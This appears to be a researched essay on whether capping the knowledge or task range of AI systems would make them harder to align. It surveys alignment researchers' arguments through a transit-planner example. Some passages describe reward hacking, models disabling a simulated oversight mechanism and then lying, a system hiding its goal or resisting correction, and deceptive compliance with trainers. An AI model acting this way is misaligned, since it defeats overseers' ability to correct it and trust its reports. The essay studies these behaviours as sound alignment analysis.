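# Would limiting how general AI systems are make them harder to align with human values?

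## What a cap on generality limits, and what it means to understand values

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to try to do what their operators or users want. Some people doubt this work will keep pace with the technology and propose limiting the systems themselves. One proposed limit is on generality, the range of subjects a system knows about and tasks it can do. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is far more general than a chess program.

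Critics object that limiting a system's generality could make it harder to align by keeping it ignorant. A system needs to know a lot about the world and about people before it can grasp what an instruction means, or what the people giving it care about. The usual reply is that understanding what people value does not make a system care about it. Who is right depends a good deal on what the limit removes and what "understanding" covers.

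### Why anyone proposes a cap

*A central AI alignment problem* (Nate Soares, 2022) is the best-known statement of the worry. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that some AI system will eventually master fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that its alignment will not carry over to those fields. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured the apes that left the most descendants, and hunger and a liking for sex served that end well enough while no ape could reason about descendants. Humans later became able to reason about them, but still wanted sex for its own sake and invented condoms to have it without conceiving.

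Soares argues that a system's abilities can generalize to new situations even when its alignment doesn't, because many different kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. Those lessons share a simple logical structure, much as the same laws of arithmetic underlie every sum. In his view, nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards the ones its designers intended.

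The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar case in the laboratory. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. It could still find its way around the level, but it had not learned the goal the researchers meant to teach. A toy game is weak evidence about systems that master bioengineering, but it does show that an AI's abilities can carry over to a new situation when the intended goal does not.

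Quintin Pope (2023) disputes the evolutionary analogy in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the human leap happened for reasons peculiar to evolution and so gives no reason to expect the same from AI training. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Sharp left turn discourse*, traces the disagreement to how robust people think a system's motives can be. Optimists think a robust motive to be helpful can guide a system through a wide range of situations, while pessimists doubt that the motive would survive once a system keeps revising its own ideas and options without outside help. Byrnes thought in early 2025 that nobody could settle this by observing existing systems, because none yet learned in that open-ended way.

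If nobody can make alignment carry over as far as abilities do, one response is to try to cap how far the abilities carry over. Soares himself asked for more research on the problem, though he did recommend aiming the first very capable systems at simple, limited goals.

### Generality, skill and agency

Proposals to hold AI back limit different things. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that in late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart their systems get, with safeguards in place before each increase. This would limit a system's skill, but the system could still know about everything and take on any job.

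In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants governments to forbid systems that have all three. The chapter *Engineering the future*, on the Keep the Future Human website, gives examples of systems with only one of these properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but narrow and not especially intelligent. A small language model is general. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. Aguirre would also allow some pairings, such as an intelligent and general "oracle" that answers questions but takes no action. A developer could therefore meet his conditions by giving up autonomy and keeping generality. His main instrument, a hard limit on the computing power used to train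 and run a model, is less selective, since less computation would probably reduce both a model's breadth and its skill.

Agency, or how much a system acts on its own towards goals, also varies separately from generality. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) score four systems from 0 to 5 on several scales, including autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much a system can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity rises with the number of subgoals a system has to manage.

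| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These systems are old now, but the pattern still matters. The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four and less general than either chatbot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a browser and other tools, scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on every property except generality, where the two tie. Some researchers are deliberately trying to separate the properties further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes work on separating agency from the ability to predict, with the aim of building systems that know a lot but pursue no goals.

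Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, comes closer to proposing a cap on generality itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he favours very capable systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy, and expects them to pose "less severe alignment or containment challenges". He offers little argument for this expectation beyond their narrower focus. One of his examples is a system for medical diagnosis, which looks like a domain in the ordinary sense. Another is a companion for everyone, which adapts to a person's life and pushes back when that serves the person's interests. It is hard to see how such a companion could know little about people, so Suleyman's "domain" seems to restrict a system's purpose without restricting its knowledge.

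### Knowledge caps and task caps

That difference matters most here, and it is easiest to see in how developers build a language model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Most of its breadth comes from this stage, because the text contains the results of many human activities and, as Aguirre points out, a model has to pick up something of each activity to predict the text well. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards to shape how it behaves.

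For this they need a specification, which is a rule, an objective or a set of examples that defines success. Specifications are usually stand-ins for what people want, and they can be poor ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct ones. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose a city scores its transit planner on the average wait of passengers who board a bus. The planner can raise its score by cutting every route with hourly buses. The average wait falls because the people who used those routes are no longer counted.

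A knowledge cap limits what a system learns about, and developers would most naturally apply it before pretraining, when they choose the text. Some already do this on a small scale by filtering out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. A thorough cap would remove whole subjects. For instance, it might remove all material on people so that the system never forms a human model, an internal picture of how people think, judge and react.

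A task cap limits what developers train or allow a system to do, regardless of the knowledge it contains. Developers can impose one at several later stages, by fine-tuning a model for a single job, filtering its inputs and outputs, or withholding the tools and permissions that other jobs would require. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, while the other methods only restrict how it can be used.

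Standard definitions of generality blur the distinction between the two caps because they count tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI as a system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise measure generality by how many roles, contexts and kinds of task an agent can handle. On either definition, a system that had learned the contents of a whole library but only scheduled buses would count as narrow. Conversely, AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules and can't answer questions about fairness, yet the report lists it as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to several tasks in molecular biology.

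Suppose an AI that plans a city's public transport could have one of three designs. All three are equally skilled at laying out routes, and all have the same agency, because they only submit plans to the city council, which decides.

- **Design A** knows only networks and traffic: street maps, timetables, vehicle speeds, and how many passengers board at each stop. It works under a knowledge cap, and it can do nothing except plan transit.
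- **Design B** has broad knowledge, from pretraining on text of every kind, but only plans transit. It works under a task cap alone.
- **Design C** has the same broad knowledge and does any task. After planning the routes it can draft the council's budget, or write the press release that defends the plan.

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued for design B. A fourth design, with narrow knowledge and freedom to do any task, makes little sense because most tasks require knowledge of something besides traffic. A tight cap on knowledge therefore limits tasks too, but the reverse isn't true. Someone who counts only tasks will group A and B together, even though they differ in how much they know, which is what critics of a cap care about.

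Suppose the council asks for shorter journeys and adds that nobody should end up stranded. Design A has numbers for journeys, but it can't take account of "stranded" until somebody translates the word into something it can use, such as a rule that every home must lie within 400 metres of a stop. If the translation is good, Design A can follow it exactly, and the values are then in the planners' specification. Now suppose two stops each have thirty boardings a day, but one is outside a dialysis clinic and the other is outside a golf course. Design A can't distinguish them unless somebody labels them. Design B has the knowledge to tell them apart and to work out which closure the council would regard as stranding people, though it may not use that knowledge when it makes the plan.

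### What "it understands our values" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different things, and the clinic stop separates them.

In the ordinary sense, understanding values means being able to predict or state what people want, approve of or consider right. For example, when shown a plan that closes the stop, Design B can predict that residents will call it unfair. This sense is also the easiest to test, because the council can survey the residents and compare their answers with the prediction.

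Another is truthful reporting. When the council asks whether residents will object, the system reports what it actually predicts. It could forecast correctly and still give a different answer, for example because its training rewarded plans that won approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which researchers gave models a goal to achieve "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then produced false statements when confronted. Tests of truthfulness are harder to build than tests of prediction, because the tester needs an independent way to find out what the system predicts in order to recognize a false report.

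The remaining sense is caring about values, which in this dispute means that the values guide what the system does, even where another action would score higher. Such a system keeps the clinic stop in the plan because people need it, although closing the stop would score higher. Caring in this sense need not involve feelings. Aguirre, who writes of systems that "genuinely" care, explains that he requires neither emotions nor sentience, only a reason strong enough for people to bet their lives on the system's behaviour.

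Aguirre uses a slightly different division, in which alignment requires understanding what people want, then regularly acting in line with it, and finally caring about it. He leaves out reporting, and he separates consistent good behaviour from caring, just as an employee may follow every order without being committed to the firm. The distinction is fair, but an observer will see it only when good behaviour is no longer rewarded. As long as the clinic stop also improves the score, a planner that cares about patients and one that cares about the score will draw the same map.

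Soares goes further. He writes that a language model's ability to learn to answer moral questions as well as it answers other questions is not much evidence either way about how hard alignment is. Chimpanzees follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he sees no reason to think that enhanced chimpanzees would be readier than enhanced squirrels to give up their hunger drives once they understood what those drives evolved for. If he is right, the council can learn little from a good result on prediction about what will guide the plan.

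It also matters whose values the planner follows, because the council operates it, the passengers live with the result, and the two may disagree about the clinic. Aguirre distinguishes systems that are loyal to a user from systems that act for humanity at large, with a range in between where a system mostly obeys but refuses to harm others. A system that is aligned in the sense of trying to do what its operators or users want falls towards the loyal end. Even then, the planner needs some understanding of the passengers, because much of what the council wants is a network that they will accept.

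A cap on generality could reduce a system's ability to predict what people value, its truthful reporting of what they value, or the influence of those values on what it does. A knowledge cap most directly threatens prediction, and it also limits reporting, because a system can't truthfully report a forecast it can't make. Its effect on action is less obvious, since Design A can still follow good rules that people wrote for it. A task cap leaves the pretraining text unchanged, but the model may still lose some of what it learned from that text when it is fine-tuned for a single job.

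## The case that broad knowledge makes alignment easier

Critics of a knowledge cap start from the gap between the words of an instruction and what the person giving it wants. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any written specification leaves out things that people want.
2. Filling those gaps takes knowledge of people and their circumstances.
3. A system gets that knowledge from broad training.
4. A knowledge cap therefore removes what would have filled the gaps.

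The argument doesn't touch a task cap like the one on Design B, the transit planner with broad knowledge and a single job.

### What a written instruction leaves out

The best-known illustration of the first step is *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines a person in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. It doesn't accept English, so the person uses a photo to identify the mother and requests that she be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes, killing her and throwing her body high into the air, which satisfies the request.

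The person could add a ban on explosions, but then the mother might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each added rule excludes only a bad outcome that somebody has already thought of, and there are always more. Yudkowsky also considers her health, her state of mind and the life of the family dog, and concludes: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

A firefighter who heard "get my mother out" would not need the request patched, because the firefighter knows what people want for their mothers and also wants this one to live. The Outcome Pump lacks both the knowledge and the desire, so the story can't show which matters more. Yudkowsky objects to reading the story as a claim about knowledge. In a note added in May 2024, he points out that it involves no AI and that its subject is how much information it takes to describe human values. He thinks this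 bears on what designers would have to get a superintelligence to want, not on what it could understand or predict. The story therefore supports the first step well but doesn't support the second.

Real machines have failed in the same way on a smaller scale. Melanie Mitchell describes examples in *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022). A programmer tried to stop his Roomba vacuum cleaner from bumping into furniture by rewarding it for speed and penalizing it whenever its front bumper hit something. The Roomba learned to drive backwards. An image classifier did suspiciously well because the different classes of picture were stored in databases with slightly different access times, and it classified each picture by how long the file took to open. Neither system contained any knowledge of why people avoid hitting furniture or sort pictures.

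In both cases, though, a person noticed the problem and could fix the rule. A vacuum cleaner has few ways to go wrong, so its rule is missing few clauses. Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he treats genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent as a separate case. Every specification has gaps, but they do more harm when the system has more ways to reach its goal.

The transit planner falls somewhere between the vacuum cleaner and the Outcome Pump. The rule that stood in for "stranded" required a stop within 400 metres of every home. Design A could satisfy it with a stop across a motorway that has no footbridge, or with a stop whose only bus leaves at five in the morning. The council can forbid each of these once it has seen it, but Design B already has the knowledge to recognize that a resident in either position is stranded.

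### The fallacy of dumb superintelligence

Mitchell has made the best-known case for the second step, though she was arguing about whether AI could destroy humanity, not about caps. At a public debate on 22 June 2023 on whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat" (The Hub, 2023), one example under discussion was an AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate the humans who emit the carbon. Mitchell called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. She argued that a machine smarter than humans in every respect must have enough common sense about people to understand why they made the request. In *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Seth Herd (2023) traces the phrase to Richard Loosemore, who was using it by 2012.

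Mitchell had already gone further in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019), an essay answering the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had used a similar climate example. She argues that human intelligence is a tightly integrated system whose parts, including emotions and a sense of self, can't easily be separated. She expects the same of any generally intelligent machine. Its goals would develop along with the rest of its mind, and "common sense, values and social judgment" would temper how it pursued them. This claim is stronger than the fallacy, which concerns only what a machine would understand, because it also predicts what the machine would do. Most alignment researchers reject it, and Herd agrees with them that knowing what somebody means doesn't give a system the goal of doing it.

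The case against a knowledge cap rests only on the weaker claim. Mitchell's reply works for a machine that outdoes people at everything, because that includes understanding people. It doesn't apply to a machine that is better than any expert at atmospheric chemistry but knows nothing about people. Such a machine could well fail to see what is wrong with removing the people who emit the carbon. Designers would be deliberately building a dumb superintelligence if they thoroughly capped a machine's knowledge but let it become very skilled and gave it a wide choice of actions.

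That leaves the third step, that broad training supplies the understanding. In 2022, Mitchell still called getting machines to grasp humanlike concepts the most important open problem in AI. *Alignment is proven tractable* (2026), a forum essay, argues that language models have since changed this. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom could reasonably say that nobody knew how to define "happiness" in computer code. A language model doesn't need such a definition, because it has learned from countless examples how people use the word. The essay describes a child asking a model how to find the farm where the family dog went to live. The model inferred that the dog had probably died and told the child to ask their parents. Matthew Barnett drew a similar conclusion from GPT-4 in 2023.

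*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines seven model families using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five categories, including loyalty, authority and sanctity. The models had a distinct internal pattern for each category after pretraining alone. Later training strengthened some patterns and weakened others, but did not create them. This is good evidence that moral concepts come from predicting text. It is weaker evidence about how broad the text has to be, because all of these models learned from text of nearly every kind.

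The AI researcher known as Davidad argues for a bolder version of the third step. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, he accepts that strategic ability can exist without moral ability, as it does in the game-playing program AlphaZero. But he now thinks the most efficient way to build strategic ability in practice involves learning "basically all human concepts", and that this makes alignment much easier than he used to believe. If so, a knowledge cap would make a system less capable as well as harder to align. His partner in the dialogue objects that language models give contradictory moral answers depending on how people phrase the question. Davidad concedes that models still often try to deceive their users.

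### Pointing at a concept the model already has

Even if a model has a concept of what people want, developers still have to connect that concept to the model's behaviour. In *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), Herd argues that this is much easier than building the concept from nothing. He compares the task to teaching an alien the meaning of "kindness". A teacher who shares no language with the alien can only show it many examples of people helping each other, and it may learn something related but wrong, such as charity with a negative connotation. A teacher who can read the alien's mind can wait until it thinks of kindness and signal "that!". If the alien speaks some English, the teacher can use the word.

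Herd describes several ways to do this with a machine:

- **Feedback on answers.** People judge a limited set of a language model's responses, and further training favours the kind they prefer. The preferences carry over well to other questions, Herd thinks, because the model's concepts are already well formed and need only a little pointing.
- **Instructions in plain language.** The designer of an AI agent built on a language model writes its top-level goals in English, and the model's knowledge gives the words their meaning.
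- **Direct wiring.** Steven Byrnes has proposed getting a system to think about a concept such as human flourishing, recording which of its internal units are active, and connecting those units to the part of the system that judges how good things are. The concept then becomes what the system values most.

All three depend on the concept already existing. Herd thinks prediction is a better way to form it than reward, because a prediction can be compared with everything that happened, while a reward is a single number. His plan also assumes that developers can pause training after the concepts have formed and before the system becomes dangerous.

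The first two methods are close to how companies now build chatbots. *Alignment is proven tractable* cites InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 fine-tuned on human feedback. Evaluators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. So a modest amount of fine-tuning did more to make a model do what users wanted than a much larger stock of learned knowledge did. Anthropic goes further by training its Claude models with a written list of principles, which would be useless for training a model that had never learned what the words meant.

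Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) have since proposed in *The Persona Selection Model* that training selects a whole character rather than a single concept. In their account, a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, pretraining on a narrow selection of text would leave developers with fewer characters to choose from, and perhaps none who understands people well enough to be a good assistant.

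Herd is cautious about how well pointing will work. The functional meaning of a concept can shift if any part of the network keeps learning, and a concept that fits today's circumstances may fit badly in very different ones. He wouldn't trust a language model's grasp of "human flourishing" in every context, so he prefers a humbler target, roughly "do what I mean, and check with me". Even this target is a concept about people, since a system can't do what somebody means without some idea of what they are likely to mean. In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), he also worries that a system that starts out well disposed may think carefully about its goals and reinterpret them.

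### How many labels a learner needs

A calculation with made-up numbers, based on the reasoning in Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008), shows why a little guidance can be enough. Suppose the transit planner has to learn which stop closures the council would accept. Each closure has twenty yes/no features, such as whether another stop is within 400 metres, whether a clinic is next door and whether buses run after dark. That makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible situations. The council teaches the planner by labelling situations "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

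A learner with no prior concepts treats every possible way of sorting the situations as equally likely. A label on one closure then gives it no information about any other, because for every rule that fits the labels so far and accepts the next closure, another fits them equally well and rejects it. The learner therefore needs a label for each of the 1,048,576 situations, which would take the council about six years at one label a minute for eight hours every day.

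Now suppose a learner already holds 1,024 candidate concepts, one of which is right. In the best case, the council can always find a closure that exactly half of the remaining candidates would accept. Each label then halves the list, and after 10 labels only the right concept is left. In the worst case, each label eliminates only one candidate, and the learner needs 1,023 labels. If the council picks closures at random, and each wrong candidate disagrees with the right one on half of all situations, the chance that any wrong candidate is left after 20 labels is less than one in a thousand.

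A learner with more concepts to choose from needs only a few more labels. In the best case, doubling the number of candidates adds one label, so a learner with a million candidates would need about 20. Lacking the right concept is a much bigger problem, because the learner will either settle on a wrong one or find that nothing fits.

Design A could do even worse, because it might lack the features that distinguish the clinic stop from the golf-course stop. It would then treat both as the same situation, which the council would label "unacceptable" on one occasion and "acceptable" on another. More labels wouldn't resolve the contradiction. Someone would have to add the missing feature by hand, which is feasible for clinics but hard when nobody has thought of the feature.

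### What labels cannot settle

The right concept is harder to identify when a wrong candidate closely matches it. If the two agree in 99 situations out of 100, the council needs about 300 random labels for a 95% chance of catching the difference. If they agree on every case the council labels, no number of such labels will distinguish them.

"What people want" and "what raters approve" could easily be such a pair. Suppose a plan keeps the clinic stop but moves the last bus to ten minutes before the evening dialysis session ends. Raters looking at a map would approve the plan, but the patients would be stranded. If the labelled cases include no plan like this, both concepts fit the labels perfectly. If they do include one, the raters will label it "acceptable", which counts against the right concept. Honest mistakes by raters can therefore favour the wrong concept, and adding more labels from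 the same raters makes the problem worse.

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that any process for collecting data on what people want is at best a proxy for what they want, and that the data always fit the process at least as well as they fit the values. He suggests that a model that already has a simple internal representation of human values might still use it as a convenient approximation to the data, provided that the data are good enough to steer the model to that representation and too noisy to reveal how people produced them. He warns that there may be no amount of noise that meets both conditions.

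Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values. Given such a representation, he thought there was a 10–20% chance that later training would make the system act on it. He gave the whole route about a 10% chance of working in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term. These are one person's guesses from 2020, but he expected the route to fail even though he was fairly confident about the third step of the argument. Herd concedes in a reply to a reader that training on human feedback may well select a poorly specified and potentially dangerous goal from the model's knowledge, such as doing "things people like in these contexts".

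Broad knowledge also supplies both rival concepts. A system that had never learned about people could not aim to please its raters, although it could still learn to exploit any pattern in their mistakes.

### Concepts that form early

If the labels fit two concepts equally well, the outcome depends on which one the learner is already inclined to use. In the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds reason for some optimism in pretraining on human text, which requires models to grasp concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early. He accepts that a system can know what honesty is without caring about it, but argues that learning the concept early makes the concept more likely to structure the system's motives.

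He uses this to answer Soares's comparison with evolution. Natural selection could never have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because humans had no concept of it until recently. But an AI model probably contains the concept its developers want to aim at before they start shaping its behaviour, so they have the option of aiming at it directly.

If a model learns about honesty early, that might favour honesty over the rival concept of pleasing raters. Honesty comes up constantly in ordinary text, while the habits of one company's raters become relevant only once fine-tuning begins. But the idea of telling an audience what it wants to hear is also common in ordinary text, and a model probably learns that early too.

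The claim about timing has some direct support. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examines 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, from the first 36,000 steps of its pretraining. At each snapshot, the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect a property from the model's internal activity. They counted the property as present once the probes' average accuracy reached 70%. Moral content that depends on a single word reached that threshold within 1,000 steps. Moral content that depends on how several words combine took about 5,000 steps, and grammar took 6,000.

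The 1,000-step result is weaker than it looks. A method that only counts which words appear gets 86% on the single-word examples, so a probe could do well on them before the model had learned a moral concept. The same method gets 63% on the combined examples, which makes the 5,000-step result more informative. Even so, the probes beat that figure by only about 8 percentage points at that point.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) finds that the relationships between moral concepts also settle early, well before probes reach their best accuracy. The pattern reflects the statistics of the training text. The study found no evidence of the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory predicts, but its test was too small to rule that grouping out. Both studies show that moral concepts are available early, which is the premise of Carlsmith's argument.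 Neither measures motives, so it remains open whether these early concepts go on to guide behaviour.

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that current systems would turn out to have strange and alien motives if anyone fully understood them. This worries him less than it worries Soares and Yudkowsky, because he thinks a system can be safe without having human values exactly right, as long as it follows instructions and reliably refuses chances to seize power.

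If a cap on a model's knowledge removed most of the text about people from its pretraining data, the model would learn a concept such as honesty late or not at all, and developers would have to teach it by fine-tuning on labelled examples.

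## The case that understanding values is not caring about them

Defenders of a knowledge cap can accept that a capped system would learn a concept such as honesty late or never. They doubt this would be much of a loss, because a system can know exactly what people value and still pursue something else. This argument is older than today's language models, and the people who developed it were answering critics rather than defending caps. Those critics thought a sufficiently intelligent machine would be safe because it would understand its instructions.

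### The genie that knows

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the argument its best-known form in 2013. He imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ending up in a heap of ashes. A superintelligence would be smart enough to understand the request and powerful enough to grant it, and nobody built it to hate him. That leaves the possibility that it understood what he meant and didn't care.

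Bensinger was replying to Richard Loosemore, the early critic of "dumb superintelligence". Loosemore had argued that a machine that confused human pleasure with a dopamine drip would be so confused about everything else that it could never become powerful. Bensinger agrees that a powerful machine would know the difference. But he argues that programmers write the goals earlier, for a "seed" system that then improves itself, when neither they nor the seed fully understands human values. The resulting superintelligence understands those values very well but still pursues whatever goals the programmers wrote.

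Bensinger argues that programmers can't leave it to a superintelligence to make itself care about their true intentions. They could tell the seed to replace its goals once it is smart enough to work out what people want, but they would have to write that instruction before the seed knows what they mean by it. They would therefore have to supply criteria for recognizing the better goals, and any mistake in the criteria would shape what the system turns into. If they found a way to make the seed care about their true intentions, Bensinger would consider the problem solved.

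As Matthew Barnett (2023) points out in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, the genie in this story is too faithful to the goal its makers gave it and ignores only the intention behind that goal. A transit planner scored on average waiting time could likewise cut the hourly buses while correctly predicting that residents will be furious, because their anger doesn't affect its score.

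### Why knowledge doesn't bring goals with it

Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system could care only about the average wait at bus stops. The "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a goal too complicated for the system to represent.

The thesis is about which minds are possible. If it is true, we can't conclude that a system is well-meaning just because it is very intelligent, but we also can't use the thesis to predict which goals a particular kind of training will produce. Someone could accept it and still expect that systems trained on human writing will usually turn out decent.

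Bensinger argued in 2023 that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences, which is a reason to expect knowledge and goals to separate in practice. If the transit planner wrongly believes that passengers don't mind changing buses twice, its forecasts of passenger numbers will be wrong, and the errors will show up in the data. A defect in reasoning that causes one such mistake will probably cause others in unrelated subjects, so training on almost anything helps to remove it. But if the planner's beliefs are all correct and it prefers short average waits to a network that strands nobody, none of its forecasts will fail, and getting better at forecasting won't change the preference.

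Critics answer that developers choose which errors to penalize in training. If they penalize every plan that strands somebody, a wrong preference lowers the system's score as much as a false belief does. Bensinger replied that a system with an unrelated goal could work out that behaving as its trainers want will help it achieve that goal. It would then get the same score as a system with the intended goal, so training couldn't favour one over the other. This is possible, but only if the system already has goals beyond the training task and can reason about its trainers. Developers' corrections may well shape what a system prefers before it gets that far.

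Soares's example of contraception is also meant to show that there has already been one case of understanding a goal without caring about it. MIRI observed in its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex to be for don't suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent. It concluded that designers must deliberately build a system to pursue the intended goals, because it isn't enough for the system to work out what they are.

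Carlsmith replies that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them care about. This weakens the analogy without removing it. Human history shows that learning a trainer's aim late doesn't displace existing desires, but it can't show what happens when a learner has the right concept from the start. But early humans did have a concept of children, which is fairly close to fitness, and people still ended up loving the children they have without wanting as many as possible. Evolution had no way to look inside a brain and select the concept, whereas developers might.

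The reply also works only for systems that have the concept. A transit planner that learned nothing about people would be like the early humans, with a goal that stands in for something it has no concept of. If somebody later removed the cap and let it read about dialysis patients, the analogy would fully apply.

### When the goals go in

Bensinger's argument assumes that programmers must fix a system's goals before it understands human values, and that they can no longer change those goals once it does.

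The second assumption rests on simple reasoning that any capable goal-directed system could carry out. A system whose goal is to minimize average waits can predict that waits will be longer if its operators make it care about stranded passengers instead. The change would work against its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change, or to hide its goal so that nobody tries. This doesn't require a survival instinct or hostility towards the operators. A system too weak to foresee the change, or to do anything about it, doesn't pose this problem.

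The first assumption came from a forecast about the order in which abilities would arrive. Barnett suggests that researchers at MIRI expected machines to understand natural language only just before they reached human-level general intelligence, which would be too late to make use of it. In 2010, Yudkowsky applauded another writer's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder" than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect abilities like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 so early, before AI could match people in general scientific ability.

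Seth Herd builds on this in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence*. He agrees that if a system might improve suddenly and unpredictably, letting it learn before aligning it would be "madness", because it could become smart enough to escape before anyone could stop it. But he argues that deep neural networks learn at a fairly predictable pace, at least until they reach human level or begin to improve themselves. Developers can therefore pause partway, when a network understands something of human values but is not yet dangerous, and use that understanding to set its goals.

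Companies already build chatbots in roughly this order, with pretraining before fine-tuning, so the first half of the timing argument is false for these systems. The second half could still prove true of their successors. Herd expects the smooth progress to end once a system starts to reflect and direct its own learning, and he leaves open whether the initial alignment would survive that. Developers also have to choose the stopping point well, and if they are competing, they may not stop there.

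A knowledge cap would undo the change that Herd's reply relies on. Suppose developers train a system on chemistry and engineering, leave out people, and let it become extremely skilled. It would then gain dangerous abilities before it had any understanding of human values, which is the order that worried Bensinger in 2013. Soares agrees that one possible reason for pessimism, that humanity would be completely foreign to an AI developed with very little exposure to it, doesn't apply to language models. It would apply to a system under a strict knowledge cap.

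This would be dangerous only if the system became skilled enough to resist correction, and a narrow system might never become that skilled. On this point, the case for capping generality depends on keeping the system weak or confined.

### What GPT-4 changed

In his 2023 essay, Barnett argued that GPT-4 had solved much of a problem that MIRI used to consider hard. He calls this problem value identification or value specification, and it means producing an explicit function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would judge. This is a step between understanding human values and caring about them. Barnett didn't say that MIRI had expected AI to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

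Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask models like GPT-4 about all kinds of outcomes and treat the answers as an adequate "human value function". Understanding values isn't enough to provide such a function, because a system that understands them might lie when asked or stay silent. GPT-4 gives its verdict in plain text that anyone can read. Developers would still have to get some system to pursue what the function rates highly.

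Barnett supports this history with MIRI's own publications. In 2016, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In the same talk, he distinguished specifying the right objective from connecting the system to it, and treated both as work to be done. Barnett concludes that MIRI thought both were hard, and that one has turned out to be easier.

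Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought, at any point since 1996, that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. As in his note on the Outcome Pump story, he said the difficulty is in shaping what a system wants, which he considers hard even when the target is simple. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. A working machine might include them, but improving them shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about building one.

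Soares replied that answering ethical dilemmas as well as an average person does is far from picking out something that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as hard as it can. A function can match people's judgments in every familiar case and still give its highest rating to a strange outcome that merely looks good to them. Barnett answered that if ordinary people can pick out what is worth pursuing, then GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares doesn't think ordinary people can, at least not directly or in a form that designers could connect to a superintelligence. He does think careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing the system at whatever they would conclude after enough thought. He considers that more manageable than getting an AI to aim at anything in particular.

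A more technical objection in the same debate is harder for Barnett to answer. Knowing more about the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without broad knowledge it takes 1,000 bits of information to describe "what people want" and 990 bits to describe "what raters approve", and that with broad knowledge the figures fall to 20 and 10. If each extra bit halves the chance that training settles on a goal, the wrong goal is 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as the right one in both cases. The gap could just as well narrow or reverse with broad knowledge. But the example shows why making human values easier to describe isn't enough to make them the more likely result, since that depends on how many bits they take compared with rival goals.

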